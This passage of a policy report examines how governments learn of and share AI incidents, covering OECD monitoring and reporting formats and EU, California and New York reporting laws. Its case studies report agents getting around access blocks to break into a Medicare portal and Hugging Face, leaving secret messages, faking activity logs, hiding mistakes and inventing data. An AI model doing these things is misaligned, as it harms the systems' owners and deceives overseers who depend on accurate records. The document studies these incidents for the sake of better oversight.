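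It is less clear when OpenAI found out. The company says its own security team discovered the unusual activity, but its disclosure gives no date. Patrowl's *AI Agent Incident OpenAI x Hugging Face* (2026), a blog post by a security firm, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI made the connection only after reading Hugging Face's post on 16 July. OpenAI said the report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

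A duty to notify governments could have produced an earlier warning only if OpenAI knew before 16 July. Otherwise, the first warning could only have come from the victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face did report the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but it did not know whose agent had attacked it.

After the first press reports, AIM's records gained new facts only as the companies released them. On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services, and an AIM record with that date mentions four other platforms. Fortune reported the next day that OpenAI was still promising to publish more of its account of the incident in the coming weeks. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), dated 6 August,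 adds that agents had coordinated for months.

More news coverage did not always make the monitor's records more accurate. The OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) links the breach to trials of a new feature for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI's disclosure describes a test of hacking ability and does not mention the feature. The monitor's software may have merged two topics from one article.

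The AI Incident Database handled the same story better, though more slowly. Its *Incident 1604* (2026) collects 12 reports in one entry, with an editor's timeline that runs from early July to an outside reconstruction of the attack on 25 September. The entry shows which dates come from a company and which the editor inferred.

At least one government agency used the companies' own reports of the breach. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, published advice on defending against such attacks, citing sources that include OpenAI's post, Hugging Face's disclosure and a later technical timeline. These citations do not show how IMDA first heard of the breach, but the advice required technical detail that AIM's short summaries do not contain.

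### Incidents that stay inside companies

The breach reached the press because the victim noticed it and chose to publish, but many incidents have no outside victim. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI described six more cases of misbehaviour by its models (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). They happened during training or testing and included attempts to hide mistakes, invent data and act without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI also promised to disclose such cases more systematically.

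The number of undisclosed cases may be very large. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites an Axios report from late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. AIM's database, which goes back to 2014, has fewer than 20,000 records. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since many of the episodes may be trivial and an episode isn't necessarily an incident. Still, the two companies' internal logs may well contain more early signs of trouble than the world's press has reported in twelve years.

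The OECD recognises this limit. In its trends paper, it notes that large AI companies track and share information about incidents but keep most of it confidential, according to NRAT's *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts. News reports and court rulings can therefore give only a partial picture. In the formula above, *p* is close to zero for these events, and better software for reading the news would not raise it.

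### What a news monitor does well

AIM also finds harm that an official reporting system would probably miss. The December records include a fabric seller in Vietnam who used ChatGPT to copy a designer's patterns, and a South Korean student who cheated in exams with AI and a hidden camera. Neither had any reason to tell a regulator, and the AI developers may never have heard of the cases. AIM found both without a reporting law or anyone's cooperation.

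The monitor's stated purpose is to help policymakers and others understand the risks of AI and, over time, to show patterns. A delay of a few days makes little difference to that work, and some biases matter less than one might expect. If the press overreports American companies by the same margin every year, a rise in their reported incidents is still evidence of a real increase.

Biases that change over time are more serious. They can come from events such as the surge of interest in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, or AIM's switch to new software two years later. The OECD sensibly responds by studying each theme's share of coverage, because a general increase in attention affects all themes and largely cancels out. Using shares does not correct for changes in which themes interest journalists. After a scandal about chatbots and children, for example, cyberattacks' share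 of coverage could fall even if there were as many attacks as before.

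## Would a report in the OECD format work as an alert?

A report in the OECD format would make a poor alert as it stands, but a government could adapt the form. The OECD wrote its common reporting framework for incidents that companies and public agencies report themselves, without waiting for a journalist to notice. A report can meet all of the OECD's requirements without giving the date of the incident, the country or the name of the AI system. The form also has no place for some things recipients need to know before they can act, such as whether the danger is over. It does cover most of the basic facts for a first warning, and a government could make it usable by dropping about two-thirds of the items and adding a few new ones.

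### From 88 candidates to 29 items

Perset and colleagues started from four existing ways of describing AI systems, incidents or faulty products:

- the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, with 37 criteria;
- two sets of categories that the AI Incident Database uses, with 88 criteria between them;
- the OECD's Global Portal on Product Recalls, which collects recall notices from 47 jurisdictions and describes each with 16 criteria;
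- AIM, the OECD's own incident monitor, with 27 criteria.

These lists have 168 entries. The OECD counted 88 candidates, presumably after merging entries that overlapped, and kept 29. It kept ten because they are "recurrent", meaning they appear in at least three of the four sources. It kept the other 19 because they are "complementary", meaning they add something important that the recurrent ones leave out, such as who is submitting the report or how large the harm was. The OECD sorts the 29 into eight groups, which it calls dimensions.

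| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (title, date, country and so on) | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 88 | 29 | 7 |

The OECD cut technical detail the most, keeping four of the 25 candidate criteria about training data and the model. That makes sense for a form that anyone may fill in, since few people outside an AI company know how it trained a model.

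The method of selection helps explain why the form suits research better than emergencies. None of the four sources is meant to warn people during an incident. The recalls portal comes closest, because authorities use recall notices to tell people to stop using a product, but they issue these notices after deciding what to do. A question such as "is this still going on?" was unlikely to appear in three of the four sources, so it could have entered the form only as a complementary item, and the OECD did not add it.

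### The seven mandatory items

A valid report needs a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm.

The submitter chooses one or more of six links between the system and the incident. The system may have directly caused the incident, as when a self-driving car misreads a road signal and crashes, or only contributed to it. It may have failed to act, as when a fraud detector misses a suspicious payment. The other links are overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law.

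The date, the country, the system's name and its developer are all optional. Someone could therefore submit a complete report about an AI system that deletes hospital files without identifying the system or the hospital's country. Making the country optional is especially odd because Perset and colleagues give it as an example of a recurrent criterion, one that most existing schemes already include.

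This is probably because the OECD wants anyone to be able to report. A patient who received harmful advice from a chatbot may not know which model produced it or when the problem began. But supporting material and the submitter's details help whoever checks a report from a stranger.

Governments that exchange alerts know who the sender is, but they need to know immediately where and when something happened. In the first hour, the sender may have no supporting material, or only documents that it can't share. The item for supporting material accepts free text, so an official could probably write "none yet", unless the receiving software rejects it.

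However, the form's fixed answers would be useful in an alert, because officials who work in different languages can sort and compare ticked boxes much faster than paragraphs of text.

### Could the severity levels decide when to send an alert?

The severity item has five levels, plus "other". Their definitions come from the OECD's May 2024 paper by Perset and Aranda.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
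| Hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an incident |
| Serious hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
| Incident | An event that leads to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment |
| Serious incident | An event that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
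| Disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources |

A simple escalation threshold would be to send an alert about anything rated "serious" or above. This would cover the clearest cases, such as an AI system that shuts down several hospitals and causes deaths.

But Perset and Aranda left each country to decide what counts as serious, and the reporting framework adds no criteria.

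The condition that a disruption must be irreversible is a bigger problem. If an AI error cut off a region's electricity for three days before engineers restored it, the outage wouldn't be serious under the infrastructure heading, however many people it affected, because it was reversed. It might still count as serious harm to communities. But neighbouring countries most need to hear about an outage in the first hour, when nobody knows how long it will last.

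The threshold could let through too many hazards. Almost any weakness in a medical or transport system could plausibly lead to a death and would therefore count as a serious hazard.

The levels also measure the size of the harm, not the danger to other countries. If a driverless car kills a pedestrian, the incident is serious, but other governments need an urgent warning only if cars on their roads have the same fault. A small computer break-in can matter more to them if the AI agent responsible can also reach their computers.

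In 2024, Perset and Aranda listed 11 dimensions of harm that they expected the reporting framework to address, including the harm's geographic scale, whether it can be reversed and whether it may recur. The final form has no separate item for reversibility or recurrence, and it covers geography only through the countries where the incident occurred and how widely the system is deployed.

Governments could still use the levels as one part of a threshold. They would also have to ask, at a minimum, whether the same thing could happen in another country and whether that country could do something about it now. A minor incident that clearly meets both conditions would deserve an alert more than a serious one that meets neither. The form helps a little because it lets a submitter tick several levels. An official could mark an event as an incident, for the harm so far, and as a serious hazard, for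 what might follow.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach on 24 September (*Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. The model was blocked repeatedly, found a way around the blocks, and accessed both public and non-public files. It also wrote files to an internal server. The government had no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's personal information.

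Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister gave to parliament, to reconstruct what followed.

| 2026, Australian eastern time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of past agent runs | 54 |
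| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government makes the breach public | 97 |

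An official at Services Australia could have filled in the OECD form on 24 September roughly as follows. The answers are illustrative and based on public accounts. Asterisks mark the mandatory items.

| Item | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Title* | OpenAI agent breaks into Medicare statistics portal |
| 2. Description* | An agent researching medical spending got around blocks, read non-public files and wrote files to a server |
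| 3. Relation of AI system to incident* | Direct cause |
| 4. Submitter* | Services Australia official, with email address; government body |
| 5. Date of first known occurrence | 19 June 2026 |
| 6. Countries where it occurred | Australia |
| 7. Supporting material* | OpenAI's email; the prime minister's statement |
| 8. AI system and version | Internal OpenAI model, version unknown |
| 9. Developer or deployer | OpenAI |
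| 10. Severity* | Incident; possibly also serious hazard |
| 11. Harm type* | Public interest/critical infrastructure |
| 12. Amount of harm | None measured |
| 13. Unintended or wrongful use | Not ticked: the researchers' request was ordinary |
| 14. Affected groups | Government |
| 15. Effects on human rights | None known |
| 16. Related AI principles | Digital security; safety |
| 17. Industry | Public administration |
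| 18. Business function | Research and development |
| 19. Critical infrastructure | Public health; government operations |
| 20. Breadth of deployment | Narrow: one company |
| 21. Link to training data | Unknown |
| 22. Link to AI model | Yes: the model looked for ways around blocks |
| 23. Usage rights | Restricted access |
| 24. Several AI systems interacting | None known |
| 25. Task | Other: research on the internet |
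| 26. Autonomy | Probably high |
| 27. Action taken | Repair and strengthening of the portal's security |
| 28. Steps to reproduce | Withheld |
| 29. Additional information | Investigators are checking other government systems |

The OECD form asks for a date without a time zone. The Prime Minister of Australia gave the date of this incident as 18 June. Both 18 and 19 June are probably right, since 4 a.m. on 19 June in Sydney was 11 a.m. on 18 June in California. A date alone is enough for a historical record, but a technician who searches a day's computer logs for traces of the agent might search the wrong day.

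"Direct cause" is an imperfect answer too. Perset and colleagues define it as a malfunction or an erroneous output, but the agent was working on its assigned task by means that nobody had authorised. None of the six links describes this kind of failure well, although it has become familiar among AI agents, so the official might prefer to choose "other" and explain.

Severity is the hardest item. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had accessed only aggregated statistics. A strict reader could argue that the breach was only a hazard, because it caused no disruption and no known violation of anyone's rights. Another might call it an incident, counting the unauthorised changes to a government server as harm to property. A third could choose "serious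 hazard", because the same behaviour could do great damage in a hospital's network.

Albanese drew a similar distinction in November, when he said that the direct effects were minor but the issue was serious because similar behaviour might have worse effects elsewhere, Information Age reports. An alert threshold based on harm already done would have missed this case, although other governments had good reason to want to know about it. OpenAI's agents had also tried to break into the US Department of Education's website that summer, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

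### What another government would learn

Another government would have learned from the completed form that an internal OpenAI agent, doing ordinary research, had broken into a public data portal without anyone telling it to. The government could then have asked OpenAI whether any of the company's agents had visited the country's own websites.

The mandatory items might also have made the event easier to recognise in Australia. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and arrived in a mailbox for such reports. Although it explained that a model had got in, it could easily have looked like a report of a routine software flaw. On the OECD form, the sender would have had to state how the AI system was involved, how severe the event was and what harm it had done.

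The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that recognising the incident was a real problem. It concluded that Australia had well-tested procedures for malicious cyberattacks, but that they weren't designed for novel incidents of this kind. Officials weren't sure whether the breach was new, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on.

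Yet the foreign government would still lack much of what it needed:

- **Time of detection.** The form has only the date of the first known occurrence. The recipient couldn't see that OpenAI had known about the breach for weeks, and so might have other undisclosed cases.
- **Whether the event continues.** The agent's run was over, but the weakness in the portal might still be open and similar agents might still be at work. The form has no item for any of this.
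- **Countries at risk.** The submitter can list countries where the incident occurred, but not those where it might occur next.
- **A contact.** The form includes the submitter's email address. In Australia, an email went unread for almost 36 hours, so an alert should give a telephone number that someone will answer at night.
- **A confidentiality marking.** "Steps to reproduce the incident" is a useful item for researchers, but it could also serve as instructions for an attacker. The submitter has no standard way to show who may read the answer.
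- **Help requested.** The form covers action already taken. It doesn't ask what the sender wants others to do.

An official could put all six in the description or under "additional information". But anything optional and unstructured is easy to forget under pressure, and recipients would have to read the whole report to find it.

Recipients would also want technical details to check their own systems, such as the network addresses the agent used and the software the portal ran on. Some of this information was known only to OpenAI. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI later blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, which would have partly answered the question of whether the danger was continuing.

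A better form might have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI waited after noticing the breach, though not the 54 days before that, when it didn't yet know about the breach. According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI waited because it wanted to give the government a full account, and later said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short form explicitly meant for incomplete facts would have removed that reason for waiting. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its handling of the response and offered to help develop practical ways to disclose such events.

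### First reports about nuclear accidents and bank failures

Governments have already agreed on what to tell one another after a nuclear accident. They signed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, months after the Chernobyl disaster. A state must first notify countries that may be affected of the accident's nature, time and location. It must then promptly send the information listed in Article 5, so far as it has it:

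- the time, the place and the nature of the accident;
- the facility or activity involved;
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop;
- the characteristics of the radioactive release;
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it;
- the results of environmental monitoring;
- protective measures, taken or planned;
- the release's predicted behaviour over time.

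The state must add to this information at appropriate intervals until the emergency ends. Most of the list is about what will happen next and where. For an AI incident, the closest equivalent to the weather forecast would be a list of the countries and organisations that use the same system or that its agents can reach. Developers usually know more about this than governments do.

The convention's threshold is also a better model than the OECD's severity levels. A state must give notice if radioactive material may cross a border and affect safety in another state. This test can include a small accident and exclude a deadly one that stays inside a single building.

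The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, gets both speed and detail by requiring three reports on each major computer incident. The firm must send the first within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. The firm doesn't have to explain the root cause until the final report.

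DORA doesn't cover a developer's break-in at a government website. If OpenAI had faced the same 24-hour limit, counted from 12 August, its first notice would have been due on 13 August, four weeks before it sent the email.

| | Nuclear convention | DORA | OECD form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Time of the accident | Detection time in the first report, occurrence in the second | Date of occurrence, optional |
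| Place and countries at risk | Location; notice goes to states that may be affected | Effects in other EU countries | Countries where it occurred, optional |
| Is it continuing? | Likely development, with updates until it ends | Recovery and resolution times in later reports | No item |
| Cause | Assumed or established | Origin if known, root cause in the final report | Link to the AI system, mandatory |
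| Protective steps | Taken or planned | Temporary measures in the second report | Taken, optional |
| Contact | National contact points, always available | Named people with telephone numbers | Submitter's email |
| Confidentiality | Sender may provide information in confidence | Professional secrecy rules | No item |
| Help requested | Separate convention on assistance | No item | No item |

The comparison is a little unfair to the OECD. The nuclear convention and DORA each bind known parties in a single field, and the legal system around each provides contacts and secrecy rules. The OECD wanted a form that anyone from a government ministry to a member of the public could use to report everything from biased hiring software to power failures.

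### A first message built from the OECD's items

In the OECD's reply to such criticism, Perset and colleagues explain that anyone who builds a reporting system on the framework's data format may adjust it, such as by requiring more of the items. A country could therefore make the date mandatory without asking the OECD. Perset and colleagues also expect some settings to need further guidelines, for example to collect details of causes and mitigations from people with privileged access.

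This is a good defence of the framework as a format for records. But the OECD has also promoted it as a way to identify high-risk systems faster and respond "swiftly" to incidents, and for that purpose the extra items matter more than many of the existing ones. If each country added its own items, the reports would differ most in the parts that recipients needed first. Governments that wanted to exchange alerts would have to agree on the same additions.

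The invented message below illustrates what they might agree on. It is written as if Australia had warned others on the evening of 15 September 2026, after Services Australia had confirmed the weakness, and as if OpenAI had already supplied the time of the break-in. Times are in UTC.

| Line | Illustrative text | OECD item |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | AU-2026-01, first notice, 15 September | New |
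| Title | AI agent broke into a government statistics portal | 1 |
| What happened | An internal OpenAI model, version unknown, ran commands on a public server without an account and read non-public files | 2, 8, 9 |
| Role of AI | Direct cause | 3 |
| Time | Break-in: 18 June, about 18:00. We read OpenAI's report on 11 September at 04:12 | 5, with detection time added |
| Countries | Australia. Others may be at risk; not yet known | 6, with countries at risk added |
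| Severity | Incident so far; serious hazard if similar agents can reach patient records | 10 |
| Status | OpenAI reports no continuing access. We are repairing the portal. We do not know whether similar agents are active | New |
| Certainty | Our tests confirm the weakness. What we know about the agent comes from OpenAI | New |
| Request | Check the logs of public data portals for mid-June and tell us what you find | New |
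| Contact | Duty officer, with a telephone number that is staffed day and night | 4, with telephone added |
| Handling | For governments and their security teams only | New |
| Next update | Within 24 hours | New |

The message uses nine of the 29 items. It leaves out two of the mandatory ones, supporting material and harm type, because neither would change what a recipient did that evening. It includes a line on certainty so that recipients don't have to guess which facts the sender has checked. They could then search their logs at once, which takes little effort, but wait for confirmation before cutting off a service that people rely on.

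By mid-September, some organisations might already have deleted their June logs. A message in mid-August would have been more useful, but Australia had nothing to put in it then.

A second message could follow within about three days, giving the type of harm, the groups affected, the action taken and any technical clues recipients could use. The full 29-item report would come at the end, when investigators knew the cause and the sender could tell what was safe to publish. The OECD's form is already well suited to that stage, and a public version of the report could go into AIM once the monitor accepts submissions.

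## Do reporting laws catch serious events and pass them to other governments?

A government can warn others only about events it knows of, and the developer is usually the first to know when an AI system goes wrong. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report some incidents. Most of these requirements apply only after serious harm, so they miss many events that other countries would want to hear about early. EU members have a way to pass reports to one another, but none of the laws requires anyone to warn a government outside the EU.

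### Two reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and power grids, and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the product safety regulator of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it finds that its system probably caused the incident, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious incident that also breaks EU law and harms people in several countries. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

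The regulator then has seven days to act and must notify the European Commission immediately. It sends the notification through the procedure behind the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, which already connects all 27 members. A report about a faulty AI system in Spain could therefore reach Poland quickly.

So far, though, this duty applies to almost no systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, kept Article 73's start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. Under the amended EU AI Act's *Article 113*, those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially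 modifies them, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus also changed who receives incident reports first. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the Commission's AI Office, which must promptly inform the regulator in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. The amendment does not mention the country where the harm occurred. If an American company with a representative in Ireland built a system that hurt people in Greece, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish regulator.

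Since August 2025, the EU AI Act's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI has signed the code.

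The AI Office gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the largest and most capable ones) to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

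Members of the public can also report incidents, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES's web page for the state's confidential reporting portal. Large developers must also use the portal to submit a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

New York's RAISE Act has a 72-hour reporting deadline but is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the act and Illinois's SB 315 both define a critical safety incident exactly as SB 53 does. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, so even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside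 a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of the system | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| To whom | National regulator or AI Office | AI Office | Cal OES | State authorities |
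| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; limits in the code include 5 and 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Effective from | December 2027 in practice | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Definition | Close to the OECD's "serious incident" | Same as for high-risk systems | Its own | California's |

The state laws also require little more than the date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. The OECD's form has 29 items but does not require the date.

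### Who uses the OECD's definitions and format?

The OECD has influenced the EU more than it has influenced the American states. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) names both AIM and the common reporting framework, states that the Commission wants to align with the OECD "wherever possible", and quotes the OECD's definitions in full. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is nearly the same as the OECD's, including the condition that a disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible.

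The OECD framework and the AI Act still differ in two ways that matter for alerts. The OECD has a category for hazards, but the AI Act doesn't require anyone to report them. The OECD also counts harm from any deliberate misuse, while the Commission's draft covers only use for a system's intended purpose and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

The draft is more useful than the OECD's work in one respect, because it explains what "serious" means. An injury is serious if it puts someone in hospital, for example, and a rights violation is serious if it significantly affects people on a large scale. A disruption is irreversible if it destroys records that nobody can restore, or a power substation that would take years to replace.

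A three-day power cut would still not qualify. But if the provider cannot tell after two days whether the damage is permanent, the draft says it should send an initial report anyway. Governments could usefully copy this rule for alerts, so that they send a notice even when they are unsure whether an incident qualifies.

The European Commission issued its own templates rather than simply adopting the OECD's form. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the one for high-risk systems, which was released with the draft guidance. The Commission issued a separate template for general-purpose models that November. Someone would have to match the templates' fields to the OECD's before software could move an EU report into an OECD database.

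India may offer another opportunity for the OECD's common reporting framework to be adopted. In its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, the Indian government called for a national database of AI incidents. The framework is an obvious candidate for the database's format because India belongs to GPAI, whose members approved it. But that approval did not commit any member to using the framework at home.

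### Can a report cross a border?

Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. They see this as an opportunity for the United States, because the AI Office may soon have information that would help American officials protect the public.

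The OECD isn't a country, so this provision gives no clear basis for sending it confidential reports. The Digital Omnibus also limits the AI Office, which may use information it collects through its new powers to investigate AI systems "only for the purpose of this Regulation". Lawyers could disagree about whether a warning to Japan serves that purpose, and they should settle the question before an emergency.

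In California, Cal OES may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. SB 53 does not mention foreign governments or international bodies, so reports would most naturally reach them through the federal government. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and state agencies must consider the risks of disclosing trade secrets or security weaknesses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Companies may also redact what they consider trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

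From 2027, Cal OES will report regularly on the incidents it hears about. These reports could be a good source for the OECD's records, but they would come far too late for an alert.

OpenAI's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal illustrates the difference between reporting and alerting. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August 2026, but OpenAI didn't email Australia until 10 September. If the EU code and SB 53 had both covered the breach, and both deadlines had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to tell the EU by 17 August, under the code's five-day limit, and California by 27 August. Both governments would have known at least two weeks before Australia did, and neither would have had a duty to tell Australia.

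### How the laws treated the Hugging Face breach

The new laws faced a test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under California's law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Nobody died or was injured, so only the category for deceptive models could have applied. Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions in July and were unsure about each one. They could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely used every available means to finish the task. The agents were in a test at the time, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking skills, not deception. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the breach caused limited financial damage and was far from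 causing mass casualties.

Later in August, after Snow spoke, METR's investigation found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. These findings strengthen the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it remains doubtful that the breach met the condition about catastrophic risk.

The definition has a serious flaw: officials need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer, but the developer has to report only if the model did. Cal OES defended the law by saying that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for ordinary break-ins, which other laws cover, but much less convincing for AI agents that escape a test and attack another company.

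OpenAI notified authorities in the EU of the breach, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It is less clear whether the company was required to. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Other lawyers dispute that the Act covers such cases, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

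The duty to report begins once a developer puts a model on the EU market, according to The Next Web. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the breach was an internal one it had never released. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. If the next breach involved only unreleased models, the developer could argue that it had no duty to report it.

Even a report filed on time might not have given governments much of a head start. By one account, which OpenAI partly disputes, the company realised its models were responsible only when it read Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. If so, the code's five-day limit would have expired on 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public, and California's 15-day limit on 31 July.

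According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a news report, the AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. It asked OpenAI for more information about the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic for more about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. An authority that can demand answers can learn much more than a monitor that relies on press reports, but in this case the answers would have come long after other countries needed a warning.

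OpenAI filed a report in the EU about another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months. The Commission confirmed the report but would not give its date. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an event must be before a company has to report it.

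According to The Next Web, outside researchers discovered the takeover of the wiki. A legal deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident doesn't start if the developer never notices it.

### GovAI's proposals

GovAI concludes that current laws do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that independent experts investigate them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. The public learned of the recent cases from outside researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. The EU's rules do not require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons by developers. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but the investigators agreed to cover only 18 days and not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local.

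GovAI makes seven recommendations:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to identify whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
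7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would both have helped with the Hugging Face breach, and covering internal use would have dealt with the argument about unreleased models. Identifying agents matters just as much for alerts. Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it, so it could not have told other potential victims which company to call.

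None of the seven recommendations would create a duty to warn other governments. If legislators adopted all of them, the EU and California would be much better informed, but countries such as Australia or Kenya might still learn of incidents late.

There is also disagreement about how quickly companies should report. Arnold and Llerena want much broader reporting but think that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, may allow for relaxed deadlines so that companies can concentrate on containing the damage. Relaxed deadlines make sense for a full report. But OpenAI's agents also got into accounts on four other services, and a company can't check its own systems for an intruder it hasn't heard of. For any incident that might have further victims, a better approach is one Arnold and Llerena suggest for cases where a full report would get in the way of containment, which is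 to send a simple notice first and the details later.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues took a more systematic approach, and their ten test cases also show where existing laws would fail. The scheme they tested applies eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Does it meet one of the three immediate triggers: help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen model weights or loss of control?
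4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones, so that officials should assess them together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

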